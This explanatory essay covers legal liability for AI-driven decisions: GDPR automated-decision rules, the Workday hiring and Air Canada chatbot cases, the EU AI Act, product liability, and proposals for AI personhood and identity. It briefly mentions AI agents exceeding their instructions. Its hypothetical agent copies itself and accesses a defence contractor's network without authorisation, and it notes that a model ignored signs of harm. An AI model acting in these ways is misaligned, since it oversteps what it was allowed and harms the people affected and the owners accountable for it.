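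Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

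The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation, partly because the regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even though another company sends the refusal.

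The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender might owe OQ an explanation but generally could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges treated the score itself as a decision, which placed the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, the company that had the information.

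A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that this result rests on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. The legal position can therefore change while the software and the rules stay the same. If the baker's bank were in Germany and its officers overrode one low score in ten, the bank could argue that a person made each decision. Once they overrode almost none, the score would probably be the decision in law, even though an officer still signed every refusal. It is harder to say whether the AI agent's summary could also be a decision. The summary changed the outcome in the baker's case, but it has no cut-off, so nobody can count how often a bank refuses people who fall below one.

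The ruling binds courts throughout the EU on the meaning of Article 22, but the CJEU sent OQ's own case back to the court in Wiesbaden. According to the law firm Michalsons, that court had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring. In February 2025, in a case about a customer whom a phone company had turned down, the CJEU added that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

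### A software vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and got none of them. By his account, he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only sells software, while the American statutes Mobley relied on apply to employers and employment agencies. But those statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A legal agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so the agent here would be Workday, not its program. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed the claim to proceed on this theory in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). She reasoned that employers cannot escape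 liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to a third party.

Lin wrote that, on Mobley's allegations, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, calls this sentence of the order pivotal. Lin also refused to draw an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers. According to the passage that Workforce Bulletin quotes, drawing that distinction could gut the discrimination laws.

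Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, regardless of intent. A court can therefore find Workday liable without deciding whether a program can have intentions or whether anyone at the company meant to harm older applicants.

The agency theory has a problem with control, because an agent normally acts under the control of the party it works for, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, however rarely the employer uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual rejections. A right of control is a much weaker requirement than the control condition for moral responsibility. A recruiter who never looks at the rejected applications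 has enough legal control to make Workday the employer's agent, but may have far too little actual control to deserve blame for a particular rejection.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as having a low bar. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that she rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable if its customer was not. In July she denied the company an early appeal (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

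More than 15,000 people have now joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. It would be more useful to know how much more often older applicants failed when a feature was on. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

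If Workday loses, the employers may still be liable. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The airline and its chatbot

A court can make Workday pay because it is a company, but Air Canada tried to place responsibility on a chatbot, which cannot pay. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. When he claimed the difference in fare, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

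In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In the passage Sookman (2024) quotes, the tribunal treated the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website, and the airline as responsible for everything on the site. According to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02.

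The tribunal described the chatbot as part of a website, and Lin described Workday's software as taking part in a decision. Both descriptions connected a company to what its software had done, even though they seem to conflict. Neither case required a finding that the software itself could have legal obligations.

*Moffatt* settles less than people often assume. It was a small claim, and the tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. The decision also depended on the airline's own carelessness. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot thoroughly and it had still made a rare mistake, the claim might have failed, just as the baker's claim might fail against a bank that had taken every reasonable precaution.

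An AI system's unpredictability is a poor defence to a negligence claim. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that negligence depends on whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Since AI agents are known to exceed their instructions, a company that uses one must expect that its agent may do so. A court may soon consider how much care developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

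### What the AI Act asks of the person in charge

These lawsuits followed harm, while the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, tries to prevent it by imposing duties on companies. The duties are stricter for uses the Act classes as high-risk, which include recruitment and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The baker's loan would count if she borrowed in her own name, but probably not if her bakery borrowed as a limited company.

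The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of failure, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The deployer, here the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. Applicants who are significantly affected by the resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

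The Act imposes these duties on the companies and none on the overseer. A bank that gave its officer sixty files a day and then blamed her for missing an error would struggle to show that it had given her the necessary support. This gives her some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. But the Act relies on a well-supported person being able to catch the errors, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that.

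It is also uncertain whether these duties would cover the agent that left out the letter. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare the ground for a human assessment, and the bank could argue that a summary does only that. The exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal matters such as their finances. A plain list of the documents in a file would probably not be profiling, but a summary that describes the baker as a risky borrower probably would be. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned a different law, the CJEU rejected a similar argument that the score was only a preparatory act.

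The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then backed 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable the bank has another year to prepare. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

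### Defective software and lost loans

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives them that right for some harms. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

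Product liability does not require fault. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm this behaviour causes.

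The directive responds directly to Matthias's argument about learning machines by making manufacturers pay for behaviour they could not predict, whether or not they were to blame. In most cases, manufacturers still have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

The baker would get nothing from this directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), loss of data, and damage to property, unless the property is used only for business. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses such as a missed loan.

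In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The differing laws of 27 countries therefore still govern fault-based claims. The baker would usually have to prove that the bank was careless and that this was why she did not get the loan, although the bank holds nearly all the evidence.

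Data protection law may help her more. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so she can demand that the credit bureau correct the false entry. People can also claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, and a company that has broken the rules avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

| EU rule | Who has to answer | What it could give the baker |
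|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank, the bureau or the earlier lender | A correction, an explanation, and compensation if one of them broke the rules |
| AI Act, on the later timetable | The provider and the bank | An explanation of the system's role, but no compensation |
| Product Liability Directive | The software's manufacturer | Nothing for a lost loan |
| National law on negligence | Whoever was careless | Compensation, if she can prove her case and the law covers financial loss |

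### Electronic persons

All these rules place liability on a human being or a company. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* notes that it was unclear which rights and duties an electronic person would have, and that the idea never reached the Commission's agenda. In 2020 the Parliament changed course and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

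The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the best-known objections to making robots legal persons in 2017. They accepted that legislators could do it, since companies are already legal persons without being conscious, and the law can give different kinds of person different rights and duties. But they argued that it would be a bad idea. People could have a robot carry out a risky activity so that the robot, rather than they, owed any damages. And if a robot violated somebody's rights, the victim might have no effective remedy, because the robot would have no money and punishment would mean nothing to it.

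Something like this happened with the International Tin Council. A group of governments created it to support the price of tin and gave it separate legal personality. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts later held that its creditors could not recover the debts from those governments.

A proposal to give AI systems legal personhood has to explain where the money for victims will come from, because personhood could shield people from liability. This objection does not show that every form of personhood for AI is a mistake. Companies also act as shields, and legislators tolerate this because limited liability encourages investment and because courts, regulators and insurers can restrict abuse.

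### Arresting a ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants for practical purposes, and would stop asking what an AI system really is. They think these rights and responsibilities can be granted separately, so a society could make an AI agent able to sign contracts and face sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

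Leibo and colleagues take one of their models from the law of the sea. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies, so claimants can sue the ship itself. If nobody appears in court to satisfy the claim, officials can seize the ship or its cargo and sell it. Nobody has to believe that the ship did wrong. They apply this to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If the agent harms someone, a court could seize its working capital or order its software "arrested".

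In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly to recognise the local Māori people's relationship to it as an ancestor. That status creates duties of care towards the river. An organisation that wants somebody to answer for its AI systems' mistakes needs them to have only a status like the ship's, which creates something to sue.

The comparison with ships is useful for agents whose owners are unknown, such as the one in the matplotlib case, but has little use at the baker's bank, where everybody knows whom to sue. A ship also has a resale value and can only be in one port at a time, whereas an agent might have no money left by the time a court acts, and a copy of it might be running in another country. Leibo and colleagues therefore want each agent to have a fixed legal address, perhaps an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, though a register would need a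 rule about what counts as one agent.

### How many AIs are there?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

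The eighteen copies could count as one agent, since they began as identical programs with one purpose, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The other company's model might be a separate agent, or it might be part of the same one because it worked so closely with the copies. These problems rarely arise with humans, because each person has one body and, for legal purposes, one continuous life.

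How much a victim recovers can depend on how many agents the law counts. Suppose a law required every AI agent to carry £10,000 of insurance, and an agent split into ten copies before doing £60,000 of damage. If the law treats the copies as one agent, the victim can recover £10,000. If it treats them as ten, the insurance totals £100,000, but the victim may have to prove which copy did what, and could still recover only £10,000. Deleting the copy responsible would hardly deter the other nine if they can complete the task without it.

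Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each action to a human, much as banking rules connect each payment to a customer. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals. They think the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions no human sees, so penalties for humans alone will not prevent every harm.

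One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Only actions taken with its secure digital certificate would count as its own. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Since the law would require identifiable human owners, every certified action would be traceable to a person.

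The A-corp is also meant to solve the counting problem by making it unnecessary to count the agents. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. An AI manager that gave an unreliable agent access to the account might lose everything, so it would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. In theory, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent aims, however many programs it contained, and would take care to avoid paying damages, which would use up its resources.

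This would work without blaming the agent, even if the agent has no interests of its own. Arbel and colleagues need only assume that a capable agent avoids whatever gets in the way of its goal, but that assumption needs testing. An explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5 when signs of harm did not, and nobody has shown that the prospect of paying damages would stop an agent in the same way.

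The argument from survival has a more serious problem: an A-corp that runs out of money because it caused a great deal of harm cannot compensate its victims, even if its failure helps the system as a whole by removing a badly run company. Arbel and colleagues would make the human owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but this would not cover accidents that no owner could have prevented. Bryson and her co-authors' objection about shields therefore still applies unless the law also requires a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

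Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that lists each AI system as a legal object, not a new legal person, and ties it to one or more identified people or companies. Software checks the system's legal authority each time it acts. This provides thin identity but leaves all the liability with those people and companies. It is probably enough for an organisation like the bank, which already has assets, a legal address and directors. The A-corp would add most where agents from many sources work together and no existing company controls them.

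### The keeper of the animal

The law has long dealt with animals, which act on their own but cannot owe damages. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, generally has to pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. For an animal such as a dog, this strict liability depends roughly on whether the keeper knew it had a dangerous tendency. In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed treating robots similarly, and the robot ethicist Kate Darling has since argued for the comparison in a book.

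Under a rule of this kind, the bank's liability would depend on what it knew. If a trial had shown that the agent dropped one attachment in twenty, the bank would have to pay when that fault harmed an applicant. Legislators could treat systems with a long record of safe use like dogs, and new and powerful ones like tigers until their keepers had shown them to be safe. Nobody would need to know whether the agent understood what it was doing.

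The comparison with animals has limits. A dog's breeder normally has no control over the animal after the sale, whereas an AI developer may update its model every few weeks and change how it behaves. A rule that made only the keeper liable would place too little responsibility on the developer. Animals also don't give advice or write summaries, so the law on animals is of little help with harm that comes from people believing something false.

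*From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, by Custers, Lahmann and Scott, explains that in many legal systems parents, like employers, can have to pay for harm even if they made no mistake themselves. Liability can rest on fault, on being able to prevent the harm, or on benefiting from the activity that led to it. The last two grounds do not imply blame.

When a bank has been careful, the most useful ground for holding it liable is that it benefits from using the agent. Suppose the agent saves the bank £5 on each file, but in one file out of 2,000 it leaves out something that costs an applicant £4,000. If lenders had to compensate applicants for such errors, the bank would pay an average of £2 a file and still save £3. At present the bank keeps the whole £5, and one applicant in 2,000 loses £4,000. It seems fairer for the bank to pay, even if its staff all did their jobs well.

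A rule that ignored blame could still be unjust. The law could make the credit officer pay for every missing letter, and that rule would be just as clear and easy to apply. But she could not prevent the errors and gains nothing from the agent. Custers and his co-authors count it as a kind of liability gap when the law makes the wrong party pay, such as the person closest to the machine. Legislators therefore have to decide who can reduce the risk and who profits from it. These questions are difficult, but legislators can answer them without a theory of moral agency.

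Automatic compensation could also lead a bank that pays £2 a file to treat wrongful refusals as an ordinary expense and stop looking for their cause, especially if the payments are lower than the cost of fixing the fault. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* warns of the opposite danger, that broad liability could discourage useful innovation. The baker might be content with £4,000, but she still wouldn't know why the letter went missing, and the bank wouldn't have to check the next applicant's file.
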